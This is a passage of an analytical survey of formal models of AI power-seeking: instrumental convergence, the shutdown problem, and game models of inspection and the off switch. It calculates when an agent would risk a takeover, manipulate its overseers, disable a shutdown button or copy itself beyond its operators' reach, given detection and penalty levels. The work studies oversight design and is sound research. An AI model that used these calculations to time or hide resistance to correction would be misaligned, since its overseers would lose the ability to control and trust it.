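Changing an agent's goals affects the two deterrents, a penalty and the threat of shutdown, differently. Suppose an agent cares about a single outcome, worth 1, that it can reach only through a takeover. A penalty just over 1 stops it, but a penalty just under 1 doesn't. The threat of shutdown never stops it, because shutdown can only take away what the agent would otherwise have had, and without a takeover this agent would have nothing it values. However, a penalty's effect depends on its size relative to the rewards. If we multiplied all the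 task rewards by ten and kept the penalty the same, the penalty would deter far fewer agents, while the threat of shutdown would have exactly the same effect as before. As the 24 rearrangements showed, a penalty has these effects only if it stays fixed while the goal varies.

### Having power and pursuing it

Most statements of instrumental convergence ignore the chance of failure. In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), Gallow points out that Bostrom moves from the claim that certain things would help with many goals to the claim that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Gallow would find it useful to be a billionaire, but he isn't at all likely to try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the money and he might fail. Thorstad makes the same distinction, calling the claim about usefulness "Goal Realization" and the claim about behaviour "Goal Pursuit".

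Some people have replied to Gallow that a superintelligent agent would acquire power at much lower cost than we do. He answers that a cost is something the agent doesn't want, so anyone who says the costs are low is assuming something about its desires. His answer is fair for costs such as lost time. It works less well for detection, because the chance of getting caught depends on how good the agent is at hiding and how good its operators are at looking. A more capable agent may well face a lower d whatever it wants, though how much it minds getting caught depends on its desires.

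Gallow also doubts that the definitions of power used in this debate can support the claims people base on them. If power means the ability to pursue one's ends effectively without incurring costs, then power is useful, but so is anything else that is cost-free. Gallow's examples are birthday candles and the ability to dance the Macarena. If power means having more options, it is not always useful, because choosing among more options takes more effort, and having more options than everyone else can provoke resentment and competition.

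Gallow then asks what an ideally rational agent, which he calls Sia, would do if we knew nothing about her desires. He assumes that the value we expect her to place on a world is the same for every world, that she is as likely to value a world a given amount above this average as the same amount below it, and that learning how she values some worlds gives us no information about how she values the others. His worlds are detailed enough to include what she chose, so she can care about the choice itself. Under these assumptions, she is equally likely to prefer either of any two acts. If there are three acts, she has at least a 25% chance of choosing each one.

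This holds even if one of the three is a takeover that the operators are certain to detect. Under Gallow's assumptions, getting caught is one more kind of world, no worse on average than the rest, and some of the desires Sia might have would make it her favourite. The independence assumption is also strong. An agent that dislikes being switched off in one way probably dislikes being switched off in other ways, just as an agent in Dreamland would probably value all the sheep-counting states alike.

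Even so, Gallow finds that if Sia's valuations of the worlds follow the same bell curve, she is more likely to choose an act the less it leaves to chance. He measures how little an act leaves to chance by squaring the probabilities of its possible results, adding the squares and taking the square root. An act with one certain result scores 1. If a takeover can end only in success or in shutdown, it scores about 0.91 with a 10% chance of detection and 0.71 with a 50% chance. Sia is less likely to choose a gamble because its value to her is an average over several worlds. Such an average is seldom extreme, and an act needs an extreme value to be the best of many.

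Partial detection therefore counts somewhat against seizing power, even for an agent that does not see shutdown as a punishment. Gallow makes a similar point about killing off humanity. The outcome might depend sensitively on how people respond, which could easily make such a plan less predictable than the alternatives.

Sia also leans towards choices that lead to further choices. Suppose that each day, for many days, she can either take that day's prize and end the game or wait for the next one. Only one complete plan takes the first prize, and all the others begin by waiting. If she commits to a whole plan at the start, she will very probably wait. She will probably wait even if she decides afresh each day, because she would take the first prize only if she preferred it to every later one.

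Gallow uses a game of Russian roulette to show that Sia's preference for acts that may lead to many choices is different from a tendency to keep her options open and stay alive. At each stage, Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game and leaves her alive, or play a round that has a one-in-six chance of killing her. If she survives, she faces the same choice again. Because playing leads to more choices, a Sia who commits to a plan at the start is, all else equal, much more likely to play than to take the safe option. An agent with this preference might well attempt a risky takeover, but it would also risk its own shutdown just to get another turn.

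Gallow wrote, in reply to a reader of a draft, that these two tendencies can conflict, because a path with more choices is usually less predictable. He had no idea which would be stronger in the decision the reader had described.

### Taking a risk for a stronger position

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) tries to preserve what he thinks is right in the idea that they will. He finds the existing theorems too narrow because they assume a particular kind of goal, such as a discounted sum of rewards, and a particular kind of environment. He uses decision trees instead. A tree starts from a single point and branches wherever the agent makes a choice or something happens by chance, until every branch ends in a final outcome. A strategy specifies what the agent does at each choice, and so determines a lottery, which gives the probability of each final outcome.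 The agent assigns a utility to each outcome and picks the strategy with the highest expected utility.

Tarsney's set-up includes chance from the start, so it can easily represent detection. A takeover that might fail is a branch with a chance event on it.

Tarsney represents ignorance about the agent's goal with a "random agent", whose utilities are drawn at random under three conditions. Swapping the utilities of any outcomes must not change the probability of drawing that set of utilities, no range of utility functions may have probability zero, and the agent must almost certainly care about something. The swapping condition plays the same role as the orbits of Turner and colleagues, but it applies to final outcomes instead of states that the agent passes through.

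An agent has more power, in Tarsney's sense, if it can bring about a wider range of lotteries. He makes "wider" precise in four ways and proves a result about each:

| Sense of power | What the stronger position offers | What a random agent does |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | Every lottery the weaker one offers, and others | Is more likely to choose the stronger position |
| Interiority | The same, with room to spare in every direction | Chooses it with probability 1 |
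| Permuted inclusion | A relabelled copy of everything the weaker one offers, and others | Is at least as likely to choose it |
| Permuted interiority | A relabelled copy, with room to spare in every direction | Is more likely to choose it |

"Room to spare" means that if the agent took any lottery available in the weaker position and shifted a little probability from any outcome to any other, the resulting lottery would still be available in the stronger position. Money or computing power might provide this room if it made the agent more likely to succeed at whatever the agent tried.

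Permuted inclusion is the closest to the 2021 theorems, and Tarsney shows why it gives only "at least as likely". In his example, going up leads to outcome A with probability 1/2 and outcome B with probability 1/3. Going down lets the agent choose between a lottery that gives A probability 1/3 and B probability 1/2, and one that gives A probability 1/6 and B probability 2/3. A third outcome always has probability 1/6. Going down therefore offers the upper lottery with A and B swapped, plus one extra lottery. The extra lottery helps only agents that prefer B to A, and they would have gone down anyway. Agents that prefer A go up, and the two groups are equally large, so going down is no more likely than going up.

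Tarsney considers whether these results are the kind of trivial truths that Gallow complained about. He concedes that the mathematics is elementary, but points out that Gallow's cost-free ability is relative to an agent's own ends, while inclusion and interiority are defined without reference to them. He also argues that the results cover several proposed convergent goals. A destroyed agent has only one lottery left, whereas a surviving agent could get roughly the same lottery by doing nothing, and also has others. Free information never removes a lottery, because the agent can always ignore what it learns.

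His more important answer concerns risk. Suppose an agent can either accept a weak position or gamble on a stronger one, with a probability p of getting an outcome it dislikes. If the stronger position has room to spare in every direction, then every agent that cares about anything will take the gamble, provided p is small enough. So the result covers what an agent will pursue at some risk to itself, which Gallow said the usual arguments neglect.

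Tarsney doesn't say how small the risk of detection must be for agents to accept it, but his definition lets us calculate a figure. Suppose the stronger position always lets the agent shift two percentage points of probability from any outcome to any other. By shifting them from its worst outcome to its best, the agent gains at least 2% of the difference in utility between the two. If the gamble fails, it can lose at most that full difference. Every random agent will therefore accept any risk below 2%. Some will accept much higher risks, but how many depends on their utilities, as in the worked example.

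This result answers the charge of triviality, but most of Gallow's point still holds. The result guarantees that agents will run some risk for a position that is better in every direction. It gives no reason to expect them to run a risk of 10% or 40%, and for an agent under observation we would want to know whether it would accept risks that large.

### Options that power cannot rank

Tarsney's definitions also leave many pairs of options unranked, including takeover and restraint in the extra-computers example when detection is partial. A restrained system can be certain of a particular job, while no takeover makes any outcome certain, even after relabelling. But takeover spreads probability over more outcomes than restraint can reach. So neither choice confers more power than the other in any of the four senses.

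Tarsney proves that no definition that ranks all positions, such as a numerical score for how much the agent can do on average, can predict the choices of all random agents. His proof compares two positions, which are easiest to picture with ten possible outcomes. In the first, the agent can rule out any one outcome, leaving each of the other nine with probability 1/9. In the second, it can raise the probability of one outcome to 1/4, leaving each of the other nine with 1/12.

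Whether the stronger position is being able to rule out an outcome or being able to promote one depends on what the agent likes. An agent that likes nine of the ten outcomes will want to rule out the other, which raises its chance of a good result to 1, compared with 11/12 from promoting an outcome. An agent that likes only one will want to promote it, because 1/4 is better than 1/9. Tarsney's conditions allow random agents to be mostly of either kind, so any score that ranks one position above the other is wrong about some population of random agents.

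Tarsney calls these agents "easy to please" and "hard to please", and the difference between them also determines how a chance of being detected affects their choices. Easy-to-please agents want to avoid a few bad outcomes, and a takeover that might end in shutdown exposes them to one. Hard-to-please agents want a better chance at a few excellent outcomes and will risk a great deal to get it. This supports the conclusion Thorstad takes from Gallow that one can't show agents to be power-seeking in any worrying sense without substantive assumptions about what they want.

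### When power is nearly absolute

Tarsney defines absolute power as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. An agent with absolute power can get its favourite outcome, so no other position can be worth more to it, whatever its utilities are. Expected utility changes gradually as the available lotteries change, so nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive. Tarsney concludes that instrumental convergence is a better guide to the behaviour of future AI systems if they have a good chance of gaining nearly absolute power. It may be of relatively little use for predicting their behaviour if they live in a world of many competing powers, as people do now, where seeking power is dangerous and rules out pleasant alternatives such as a quiet private life.

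In the worked example, letting n grow without limit makes a successful seizure as good as absolute power, since the best seized outcome is then worth almost exactly 1. But an agent that attempts the seizure still has a probability d of being shut down, so it doesn't have absolute power when it makes the choice. With nine restrained outcomes, restraint is the better choice under most of the uniform reward functions once d passes 7.4%, however large n is. Tarsney allows for this, since he expects most agents to find absolute power tempting unless the costs of seeking it are very high or their prospects without it are already very good.

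Tarsney leaves open how likely an agent would be to seek power when the chance of success is limited and the cost of failure is high, and he thinks these probabilities would be the most interesting thing to calculate. The formula (1 − d)^m · n/(n + m) is a small calculation of that kind, using the independent uniform utilities that he mentions as one possible assumption. The arithmetic is easy, but nobody has given a good reason to believe that a real system's goals come from this distribution, or from any other in particular. Tarsney doesn't claim that they are random.

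He also warns against giving the halfway mark too much importance. A 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent would be inclined to seek power would be more than enough to worry about. In the worked example, when the chance of detection is just high enough to remove the majority, half of the reward functions still favour the attempt.

An agent might also be averse to seeking power, even when power would serve its other goals. Tarsney suggests that if we know nothing about the agent's basic preferences, an attraction to power is just as likely as an aversion, so the general tendency to seek power could survive. As with the rearranged penalty, this reasoning fails if training reliably produces the aversion.

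Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who are so deferential that they will all accept any topping one of them suggests. Each friend then has absolute power over the pizza without taking power from the others. If they wanted different toppings and refused to give way, one friend could be sure of getting mushrooms only if the others couldn't prevent it. Tarsney leaves it to future work to determine when seeking power for oneself means taking it from others.

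## Decision models that price resisting shutdown

The calculations with random goals concerned how many agents would seize power. Another approach is to take a single agent with a known goal and calculate how much it would give up to stop people from switching it off. That amount depends on what might lead people to switch it off.

Suppose an AI system faces a background risk of shutdown, which exists even if it never tries to take control of its own computers. If taking control would end that risk, the system has a reason to do it. If the risk would continue after a takeover, it affects both choices equally and gives no reason for either. But if shutdown would be triggered only by an attempt to take control, the system can avoid it by not trying. A 10% chance of shutdown therefore counts in favour of taking control in the first case and against it in the last.

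### The price of ending a background risk

*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) calculates the largest cost an agent would accept to end a constant risk of being shut down. The paper is a single-author preprint and doesn't report any peer review. In its model, an agent under human control earns a reward r at each step. Humans permanently shut it down with probability p per step, after which it earns nothing. The agent can also "confront" them by permanently seizing control. This takes one step and has a one-time cost C, but afterwards the agent earns r at every step with no risk of shutdown.

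An agent that never confronts is still running after t steps with probability (1 − p)^t, and it discounts the reward at that step by γ^t. Its expected total is therefore

r + γ(1 − p)r + γ²(1 − p)²r + … = r/(1 − γ(1 − p)).

An agent that confronts immediately expects

−C + γr + γ²r + … = −C + γr/(1 − γ).

We can ignore the option of confronting later, because nothing in the model changes while the agent waits. If confronting is worthwhile at all, it is best done at the start. Setting r = 1 and making the two totals equal gives the highest cost the agent would accept:

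C* = γ/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − p)).

With γ = 0.99 and p = 0.01, complying is worth 50.25 and a free takeover is worth 99, so C* = 48.75. The agent would give up almost 49 steps' worth of reward to end a 1% risk of shutdown. With γ = 0.9 and p = 0.1, C* is about 3.74. The risk is ten times as high, but this agent cares much less about the later steps that a takeover would protect. An agent with γ = 0.5 would give up no reward to take over, even if it were certain to be shut down after the current step.

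The agent's incentive to take over comes entirely from the background risk p. When p = 0, C* is −1, so even a free takeover would leave the agent one step's reward worse off, because it gets no reward while confronting. For γ = 0.99, a free takeover is worthwhile only if p is above about 1 in 9,800 per step.

Saklakov describes p as the chance that people "feeling threatened or seeing misbehavior" attempt a shutdown. This wording suggests that something triggers the attempt, but the formula applies p to an agent that always complies. If people shut down only agents that misbehaved, a compliant agent would face no risk of shutdown and have no reason to confront them.

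Saklakov also claims that avoiding or preventing shutdown is optimal for "almost all reward functions", citing Turner and colleagues. Their theorem covers only "most" reward functions, and in the junction example up to a quarter of them can still favour shutdown. Saklakov's threshold also conflicts with the claim, because an agent that earns r per step confronts only if the cost C is less than r times C*. If the values of r for different goals are spread evenly between 0 and 1, with γ = 0.99 and p = 0.01, about 79% of agents would confront at a cost of 10, about 49% at 25, and none at 50.

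The paper's result about aligned agents, meaning agents whose goals agree with human interests, is true almost by definition. Saklakov represents an aligned agent as one for which C, a fixed penalty, is larger than anything it could gain, so it never confronts. The model leaves out how a designer would create such a penalty and what would keep it fixed.

### When a takeover can fail

Saklakov assumes that confrontation always succeeds, and acknowledges that this is a simplification. Relaxing it takes only a small change to the model, which is a new illustration and not part of Saklakov's paper. Let an attempt succeed with probability q. If it fails, the operators shut the agent down at once, so failure is worth 0. With r = 1, the agent confronts only if

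q · γ/(1 − γ) − C > 1/(1 − γ(1 − p)).

The model now includes both a background risk, p, and a triggered response, which has probability 1 − q. For an agent with γ = 0.99, the chance of success needed to make an attempt worthwhile is:

| Background shutdown risk per step | Success chance needed if C = 0 | Success chance needed if C = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1% | 11% |
| 10% | 9% | 19% |
| 1% | 51% | 61% |
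| 0.1% | 92% | Never worthwhile |
| 0.01% | Never worthwhile | Never worthwhile |

In Saklakov's first example, where p is 1%, the agent now needs a more than 50% chance of success even if the attempt itself has no downside. If compliance lowered p to 0.1%, the agent would need a 92% chance. Operators can therefore discourage takeover attempts by making them more likely to fail and by making shutdown less likely for systems that behave well.

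Shutting systems down regardless of their conduct has the opposite effect. An agent that expects to lose everything after the current step has very little left to lose, so it would make a free takeover attempt with a one-in-fifty chance of success. The threat of shutdown deters an agent only if compliance would let it keep running.

The chance of success the agent needs depends roughly on how far ahead it looks compared with how long it expects to last under human control. With γ = 0.99 it looks about 100 steps ahead (1/(1 − γ) = 100), and with p = 0.01 it expects to last about 100 steps (1/p = 100). Because the two are equal, it needs roughly even odds of success. If γ were 0.999, the agent would look about 1,000 steps ahead while still expecting to last only 100, and a 9% chance of success would be enough.

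If the chance of success changes over time, the agent's choice also includes when to confront. Saklakov mentions in a footnote that an agent that is becoming more capable might have reason to wait. With γ = 0.99, p = 0.01 and C = 0 again, and a 60% chance of success today, confronting now is worth 59.4 and complying forever is worth 50.25. But if the agent expects its chance of success to reach 90% in 20 steps, complying until then and then confronting is worth about 76. An agent may therefore comply for a long time and still have an incentive to confront. It may also confront early if it expects the operators' defences to improve.

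### Why patient agents pay more

In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) also finds that patience makes agents harder to shut down, but without assuming that they maximise a sum of rewards. The shutdown problem is how to design an agent that shuts down when someone presses a shutdown button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the button press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Thornley proves three theorems suggesting that these requirements are hard to combine.

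The First Theorem concerns an agent that can leave its shutdown button alone, try to prevent a press or try to cause one. Suppose the agent believes the chance of a press is 50% if it leaves the button alone, 20% if it tries to prevent a press and 90% if it tries to cause one. Its choice affects nothing else. If it prefers to keep running, it tries to prevent a press, because that raises its chance of continuing to run from 50% to 80%. If it prefers to shut down, it tries to cause a press.

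The proof relies on six conditions, which Thorstad (2026) states in simplified form in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. The agent must predict what it would do later and use those predictions to judge its present options. It must not care whether it has tried to manipulate the button, only about what happens afterwards. It must also be indifferent to shifts of probability between prospects it likes equally. Under these conditions and Thornley's setup, the three actions differ only in how likely the button is to be pressed. The agent must also prefer a higher chance of whatever it likes better, which settles its choice. Finally, its preferences must be transitive, so that if it prefers A to B and B to C it also prefers A to C, and they must not depend on which other options are available.

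An agent with no preference about the button would avoid this result, but the Second Theorem suggests that useful agents will often have one. For example, a factory robot might be indifferent between shutting down now and making ten more chairs. If it prefers more chairs to fewer, it would rather make eleven than shut down, and rather shut down than make nine. It is indifferent only at ten chairs, so almost any change in its prospects gives it a reason to interfere with the button.

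This reasoning doesn't work if the robot can't rank some pairs of options. It might prefer making eleven chairs to making ten, but have no preference between shutting down and making either number. Thornley calls this a preferential gap. Unlike indifference, it can persist when one of the options improves slightly. In the comments on Thornley's forum version, *The Shutdown Problem: Three Theorems*, a reader complained that the theorems were well known or simple results presented in too much detail. Thornley replied that the detail was useful for finding solutions, and that the idea that incomplete preferences might help first came from thinking about the second and third theorems.

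Thorstad objects that giving agents preferential gaps could sacrifice a lot of useful work to solve a problem that may be less serious than it looks. Researchers following Thornley's idea want agents to have no preference between futures of different lengths and to choose randomly among the available lengths. Such an agent might make good use of whatever time it has, but it would pass up many chances to do more by running for longer.

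Under the Third Theorem, agents patient enough to be useful will accept a loss now to prevent or cause a press of the shutdown button later, and more patient agents will accept a larger loss. For example, suppose an agent with discount factor γ earns a reward of 1 per step and will lose all its reward from step 10 onwards unless it disables the button now. The reward it would save is worth γ^10/(1 − γ) today, which is about 3.5 for γ = 0.9 and about 90 for γ = 0.99. The agent would give up any smaller amount to disable the button, so the patience that makes it willing to work on long projects also makes it willing to resist shutdown.

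In these results, Thornley counts an action as preventing a press only if the agent believes it makes a press less likely. The First Theorem therefore applies only when the agent thinks it has such an action available. If the agent expected the operators to notice any interference and press the button in response, it would expect interfering to make a press more likely. An agent that wanted to keep running would then leave the button alone. The definition still covers a risky attempt, as long as the agent expects it to make a press less likely overall.

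*The Law of Stop* (2026), which studies how the law should deal with interrupting AI agents, notes that Thornley leaves open whether "the actual costs of manipulating the button are always greater still". The Third Theorem shows that a patient agent would accept high costs to manipulate the button, but not whether the actual costs are higher. Operators who rely on costs to protect the button need to keep them above the level the agent would accept, and that level rises with the agent's patience.

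### What happens when people ask an agent to shut down

Thorstad has a different objection to the First Theorem, which is that nobody in Thornley's setting asks the agent to shut down before it decides what to do about the button. He compares the agent to his dog, which would rather eat whatever it picks up on a walk but drops it when asked. We can't infer from the dog's preference what it will do once he has asked.

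A request to shut down could change an agent's choice in two ways. An agent that trusts its operators could treat the request as evidence that continuing would be dangerous, and so expect better results from shutting down. An agent that cares about human wishes could object to interfering with the shutdown button after someone has asked it to stop. That objection would break the condition that the agent must not care about attempts to manipulate the button.

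Thornley argues that alignment could be hard, and that training an agent to dislike manipulating the shutdown button may be hard too. Thorstad accepts that agents won't always do what people want, but thinks it is a big step from there to an agent that ignores an emphatic warning that it is about to cause a catastrophe.

His objection works for agents that trust people, or care what they want, at least a little. To an agent that does neither, a request is only a warning that someone is about to press the button. In the version of Saklakov's model where takeovers can fail, suppose a request raises the chance of shutdown from 1% to 100%. The chance of success needed to justify a costless takeover then drops from 51% to 1%. Whether a request makes shutdown easier or harder therefore depends on how the agent interprets it, and Thornley's theorems don't cover how a trained system would interpret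 one.

### Alternatives to a takeover

*The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) compares takeover with several quieter ways to reduce the risk of shutdown. This paper too is a single-author preprint. Clark revised it through 45 rounds of review by AI models and states that this was not peer review.

Clark uses "veto" to mean people's power to change, limit or end an agent's goal, or to end the agent itself. If people intervene with probability v and the agent loses L on average when they do, its expected loss from the veto is D = vL. Reducing v therefore helps the agent, as long as doing so doesn't change what people can do, the resources they supply or how harmful their interventions are. Clark admits that this is nearly true by definition. It also doesn't settle what the agent should do, because every method of reducing v has its own drawbacks and risks.

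An agent can accept the veto, make itself indispensable, influence the people who hold the veto, or remove their power to use it. Clark measures the other three options against accepting the veto. Suppose an option succeeds with probability q and reduces the expected loss by A. With probability u it instead provokes an intervention that would not otherwise have happened, which raises the expected loss from D to D′. In the remaining cases it fails without anyone reacting. If the attempt costs C, the agent's expected gain is

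qA − C − u(D′ − D).

Suppose complete success at the agent's task is worth 100. People have a 10% chance of intervening, and the agent loses 50 if they do, so its expected loss, D, is 5. The agent is considering a campaign to influence its overseers. It loses 0.2 by running the campaign, which has a 30% chance of reducing D by 3. If the overseers discover the campaign, their response makes the agent lose 60 instead of the expected 5, a difference of 55. With a 5% chance of discovery, the expected gain is 0.9 − 0.2 − 0.05 × 55 = −2.05. With a 1% chance, it is 0.15. The campaign is worthwhile only if the chance of discovery is below about 1.3%, because the agent risks losing far more than it could gain.

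The same reasoning makes removal unattractive when the background risk is low. Clark assumes that people notice any failed attempt to remove them and respond more severely to it than to the other options. If the agent loses everything when it fails, it risks 95 to gain 5, so even an attempt that uses no resources is worthwhile only if its chance of success is above 95%. Removing people could also deprive the agent of the electricity, hardware and maintenance they supply. If these are worth more to it than D, removal is worse than accepting the veto even when success is certain.

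Clark points out that this protection is weaker for the people who run the system. Humanity as a whole supplies the electricity and hardware, so an agent could lock out a small group of operators and lose very little. An agent might also copy itself to computers that the operators don't control, and after that their response would do little to deter it. The operators would have to rely on catching the escape in progress and on the difficulty of running an independent system.

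Firms and employees face a similar choice about the people with power over them. Clark observes that they almost never try to remove those people by force, but that lobbying, withholding information and becoming "too big to fail" are common. The comparison seems useful, although it doesn't show how often AI systems would succeed at any of these tactics. Detection and punishment can make an open takeover a bad choice while leaving quieter ways of gaining power attractive.

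The gains from these quieter methods also shrink as the background risk falls. In the example, an influence campaign can recover at most the 5 that the agent expects to lose. If good behaviour reduced that expected loss to 0.5, the agent would lose more by running the same campaign than it would be likely to recover, even with no chance of discovery. Clark therefore thinks an agent will probably comply if its overseers rarely have reason to intervene.

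### When the goal is human welfare

An agent whose goal is human welfare has no reason to remove humanity, since this would destroy what it values. Clark argues that such an agent might still have a reason to manipulate its overseers. The overseers might interfere with useful work because they worry about legal liability or political pressure, and the agent could expect people to be better off with less interference.

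Whether such a goal would discourage manipulation depends on how much weight it gives to the harm to overseers. Clark considers a goal that adds up everyone's welfare. If manipulation destroys a share μ of each overseer's welfare, and overseers make up a share ρ of the population, the loss is μρ of total welfare. This is at most ρ, because in Clark's main case manipulation can't destroy more than all of an overseer's welfare.

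Clark supposes that 20,000 people oversee the leading AI systems on behalf of 8.1 billion, so the overseers' share of the population, ρ, is about 2.5 in a million. The harm to those overseers would discourage the agent from manipulating them only if doing so improved the total by less than that fraction. If 200 people in a community of 10,000 held the veto, the harm to them could discourage manipulation that improved the total by up to 2%. Spreading the veto more widely therefore gives an agent with this kind of goal a stronger reason not to manipulate the people who hold it.

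The figures are only illustrative. The 20,000 is Clark's rough estimate, and the calculation assumes the agent could achieve gains as large as the population's entire welfare. A system that improved people's lives only slightly would have much less to gain from manipulating its overseers.

The argument also depends on counting only the harm to the overseers. Many theories of welfare imply that everyone loses something when people can no longer control the systems that govern them. If the goal includes that loss, the total loss grows with the population, and the small number of overseers no longer matters. A campaign that manipulated the public as well as the overseers would harm many more people. Clark accepts that few well-developed theories of welfare count harm this narrowly, but thinks goals based on simple measurements might, because training could easily leave out the value of self-government.

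### Agents that expect correction to help

Clark's argument applies only to agents that see no benefit in having people correct them. An agent that is unsure of its goal may see an intervention as evidence that it has misunderstood what people want. In the off-switch game, a model in which an agent can let a person decide whether to switch it off, this can give the agent a reason to keep the switch working.

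An agent that is certain of its goal can still have reason to accept correction. Suppose people intervene in 10% of an agent's projects. Half of these interventions stop good work, and the agent loses 50 units of value each time. The other half catch a mistake that would have lost it 80. On average, the interventions lose the agent 2.5 units per project and prevent a loss of 4. Disabling people's power to intervene would therefore leave the agent worse off, even if doing so took no resources and nobody could respond.

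This benefit doesn't depend on how many overseers there are. A small group that catches serious mistakes can be worth keeping, even if the agent's goal gives almost no weight to their welfare. But the agent has to recognise the benefit. If it wrongly believes that it makes no mistakes, it may manipulate its overseers even though this makes it less likely to achieve its goal.

Clark conjectures that trained agents will usually see no value in correction, but concedes that current evidence counts against this. Even an agent that values correction now may value it less as it becomes more capable and makes fewer mistakes. It could accept help from its overseers early on and manipulate them later. Clark's comparison leaves out this possibility because it considers only one decision at a time.

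## Game models in which overseers respond

The decision models treat the chance of detection as a fixed number. In practice, overseers decide how closely to monitor agents, and monitoring takes time and money they could spend on something else. Their decision depends on how often they expect agents to misbehave, which depends on how closely the agents expect to be monitored.

When an overseer can respond, the agent's best choice depends on what the overseer does, and vice versa, so we can't work out an optimal policy for the agent alone. Game theorists instead look for an equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither side would gain by changing only its own strategy.

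### The inspection game

In the inspection game, one side is tempted to break a rule and the other can check, but checking lowers its own payoff. With illustrative payoffs, an AI system gets 0 if it holds back. If it seeks power, it gains 2 when the overseer doesn't inspect and loses 8 when the overseer does. Inspecting lowers the overseer's payoff by 1 but always catches an attempt, which prevents a loss of 20.

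No pair of fixed choices is stable. If the overseer never inspected, the agent would always seek power. The overseer would then start inspecting every time, the agent would stop, and the overseer would have no reason to keep spending resources on inspections. In the only equilibrium, each side chooses at random, with probabilities that leave the other indifferent between its two choices.

If the overseer inspects with probability i, the agent's expected payoff from seeking power is 2(1 − i) − 8i = 2 − 10i, which is zero when i is 20%. If the agent seeks power with probability s, an inspection prevents an average loss of 20s but lowers the overseer's payoff by 1, so the overseer is indifferent when s is 5%. In equilibrium, the overseer inspects 20% of the time and the agent seeks power 5% of the time.

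Doubling the penalty to 16 changes the agent's expected gain to 2 − 18i, which is zero when i is about 11%. The overseer therefore inspects about half as often. The agent still seeks power 5% of the time, because that figure depends only on the overseer's costs and savings. With fewer inspections, more attempts succeed, so the agent now gets away with seeking power on 4.4% of occasions, up from 4%.

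*Penalty has no Impact on Crime* (Tsebelis 1990) reached this conclusion about criminals and the police. The economist Gary Becker had argued in 1968 that the best deterrent combines maximum penalties with minimum effort at detection. According to Spengler, Tsebelis showed that Becker's argument holds only in a decision-theoretic setting, where nobody chooses the level of detection in response to the criminals. Tsebelis advised changing what the police gain and lose. In the illustration, halving the cost of an inspection would halve the rate of power-seeking to 2.5%.

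Researchers dispute how far the result extends. Tsebelis (1993), in *Penalty and Crime*, found the same pattern in a model where each side lacks information about the other and in one with more strategies. But *Does Punishment Matter?* rebuilt the game using findings mainly from the United Kingdom, and in that version harsher punishment may affect offending, though it is a less certain way to reduce crime than incentives to obey the law.

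The inspection game also changes how many goals favour seizing power. Suppose an overseer with the same costs and savings faces many agents with different goals and can't tell them apart. As long as more than 5% of them attempt a takeover, more inspection saves the overseer more than it costs. In the earlier calculation with random goals, attempts fall to 5% when the chance of detection reaches about 94% with nine seized outcomes and one restrained one, or 28% with 99 seized outcomes and nine restrained ones. Both populations end up with the same rate of attempts, and their goals determine only how much inspection is needed to reach it.

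This fails if more than 5% of agents value only an outcome they must seize. As before, only guaranteed detection would deter them, so the overseer would have to inspect every time.

### Threats and promises that have to be credible

An overseer does much better if it can commit to a rate of inspection in advance. If the agent knows that the overseer will inspect 21% of the time, it would lose 0.1 on average by seeking power, so it doesn't. The overseer then loses 0.21 on average from inspecting, compared with 1 in the equilibrium without commitment. Raising the penalty also becomes useful again. If the penalty is doubled to 16, committing to inspect 12% of the time is enough to deter the agent, which agrees with Becker's conclusion that larger penalties can replace some inspection.

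A commitment to inspect is hard to keep. Once the agent stops seeking power, every inspection finds nothing, and an overseer who was free to reconsider would stop paying for them. An agent that foresaw this would go back to seeking power. The overseer therefore needs something that makes inspections hard to skip, such as an automatic schedule or a contract with an outside inspector, and the agent has to know about it.

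Punishments raise the same problem. Suppose operators threaten to permanently shut down any system that copies itself without permission, then discover that a system worth 30 to them has made a copy and done damage worth 5. If they shut it down, they lose the 30 and the damage remains. They have a reason to carry out the threat only if they expect this system to do something worse, or if leniency would encourage other systems to do the same. A capable system can make the same calculation, and the more useful it is to the operators, the less likely they are to carry out the threat.

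In the decision models, a failed takeover automatically led to shutdown. That assumption is reasonable for an open attempt to seize control, since the operators would want to stop the system, but less so for a small violation by a profitable system.

### An off switch that carries information

In the models so far, the two sides have wanted different things. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot that wants whatever is best for a person but doesn't know exactly what that is. The robot has a plan worth U to the person. It can carry out the plan at once, bypassing its off switch; switch itself off, which is worth 0; or propose the plan and wait while the person, who knows U, decides whether to allow it or switch the robot off.

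Suppose the robot thinks there is a 60% chance that the plan is worth 10 and a 40% chance that it is worth −10. Acting at once is worth 2 on average. If the robot waits, the person allows the plan when it is good and stops it when it is bad, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. The robot gains 4 by leaving the decision to the person.

The paper's Theorem 1 generalises this. If the person always chooses correctly, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better whenever the robot is unsure whether the plan would turn out good or bad. The robot needs no threat to keep its off switch, because the person's decision shows whether the plan is good.

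This reason disappears if the model treats the person as part of the environment. Suppose the person allows 60% of plans at random, regardless of their value. Waiting is then worth 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, less than the 2 from acting at once, so the robot bypasses the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a random press is no different from a lightning strike. Models that give operators a fixed probability of pressing the button, such as Saklakov's, therefore leave out one reason an agent might let them press it.

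People also make mistakes. In the example, if the person makes the wrong decision with probability ε, waiting is worth 6 − 10ε, and the robot prefers it to acting at once only if ε is below 40%. If the robot were 95% sure that the plan was good, it would wait only if ε were below 5%. When a good plan would gain as much as a bad one would lose, the robot defers only to someone less likely to be wrong than it is. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a more realistic model, in which people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake, and reach a similar conclusion. Their example of someone a robot shouldn't defer to is a toddler riding alone to preschool in a self-driving car.

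A designer could try to keep a robot deferential by making it less certain about its goal than the evidence warrants. According to calculations in "The Off-Switch Game", this makes the robot less useful, and the loss is greater when the robot has more actions to choose from. The paper also notes that the robot in its game can learn about its goal only from the person's decision. If it had another source of information, it might disable the switch, learn what it needed and then decide for itself.

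*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) recasts the problem as a standard game of incomplete information, in which chance first draws the plan's value, which only the person sees. This shows how much the original result depends on the person knowing everything relevant.

### When each side knows something the other doesn't

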